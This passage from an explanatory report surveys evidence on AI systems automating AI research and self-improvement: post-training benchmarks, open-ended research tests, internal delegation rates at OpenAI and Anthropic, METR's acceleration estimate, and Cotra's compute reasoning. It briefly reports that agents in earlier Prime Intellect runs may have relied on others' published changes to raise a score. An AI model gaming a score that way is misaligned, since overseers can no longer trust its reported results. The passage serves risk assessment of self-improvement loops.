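Still, the agents were held to a high standard, since SDPO worked well enough to publish and most human ideas for new methods presumably fail. Epoch AI also tested only one innovation, with about 3% of the GPU-hours used to train R1-Zero. The result shows that these agents could not reliably replace a good research team on this task, but thousands of such attempts might find something if people or careful tests picked out the successes.

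#### Post-training a given base model

PostTrainBench requires less originality. An agent receives a small base model from a family such as Qwen, Gemma or SmolLM and has ten hours to improve its performance on tests that include AIME 2025, GSM8K and Arena-Hard. This is close to one cycle of self-improvement without new pretraining. According to the evidence summary *AI R&D Automation*, the best agents of early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored 25–28% on the benchmark's combined measure, compared with 51% for versions tuned by the base models' own developers.

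The developers had far more than ten hours, so the agents did quite well for the time they had. The agents are also several model generations old now. But the task is easier than improving a frontier model in one important respect, because good recipes for small models of this kind are already public.

By July 2026, according to The Decoder, OpenAI had internally used GPT-5.6 Sol to post-train Luna, the smallest model in the GPT-5.6 family. Sol did this on its own from a loosely specified prompt. This is the clearest example of an AI system carrying out the training step itself. However, Luna is smaller than Sol, and a strong model can teach a weaker one by distillation. A self-improvement loop requires a model that can improve another as capable as itself. OpenAI judged in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that no model in the family had reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

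#### Open-ended research

Agents do better at engineering than at deciding what to try. In Kirgis and colleagues' *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute to work on the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. The papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question. A second model with different agent software failed in the same ways.

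Prime Intellect, an AI company, gave newer models a research task with quick feedback and let them try repeatedly to raise a score. It also cut off internet access, because agents in earlier runs may have relied too much on other people's changes. Models differed widely in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they read noisy results. None invented a fundamentally new method, and the changes that worked resembled published ones.

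A self-improvement loop might not need fundamentally new methods in every round, because agents can increasingly fix faults and tune known techniques, but the gains from this work eventually run out.

### What AI companies report from inside

Controlled tests use public or recently public models, limited compute and a fixed problem. Inside AI companies, agents have far more compute and work alongside people who can correct them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finish research tasks that its staff hand to them, without any human help:

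| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate to agents. If they learned to keep the tasks that agents were likely to fail, the success rate would rise without any improvement in the agents. The figures also leave out work that nobody thought of giving to an agent.

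The staff clearly find the agents useful. When a survey asked hypothetically, the median researcher was willing to give up 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount to keep them. Although the agents can complete tasks, OpenAI stated in September that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. In November, the *Technical primer* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also noted that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects while people set the priorities.

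That division of labour may be shifting. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI staff said that people had come up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that the company's Codex agent had helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. The best public example of AI systems contributing ideas to a frontier model therefore involves pretraining, the stage that a self-improvement loop without new pretraining would skip.

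According to Anthropic's index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the index relies partly on ratings by Claude. The Decoder reports that Anthropic also said people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction, but that full self-improvement had not yet happened.

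After an 11-week study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's recent progress on well-defined tasks was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and that the estimate drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The speed-up appears mainly in Anthropic's unreleased models, which may be why the public record still looks linear. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump with no change in the rate of progress.

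Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. Progress comes from better software and more training compute. If each had supplied half, software would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2). Improving software takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the rate of software improvement with the same compute takes nine times the labour (3²). Cotra's range is four to nine times, and she raises her estimate for today to about ten because researchers find the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

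By this reasoning, researchers working ten times faster gave Anthropic only about twice as much progress, because they still had to share the chips for experiments. A self-improvement loop without new pretraining would face the same constraint. Short training runs save time in each round, but finding something worth training still takes experiments.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, and Cotra thinks the effect could compound very quickly. This is the strongest evidence so far that AI systems can speed up their own development, but it concerns Anthropic, which keeps pretraining new models. METR saw separate data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The main published measure is a single index of ability, so readers cannot tell from it how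 much of the faster progress came from training existing base models further.
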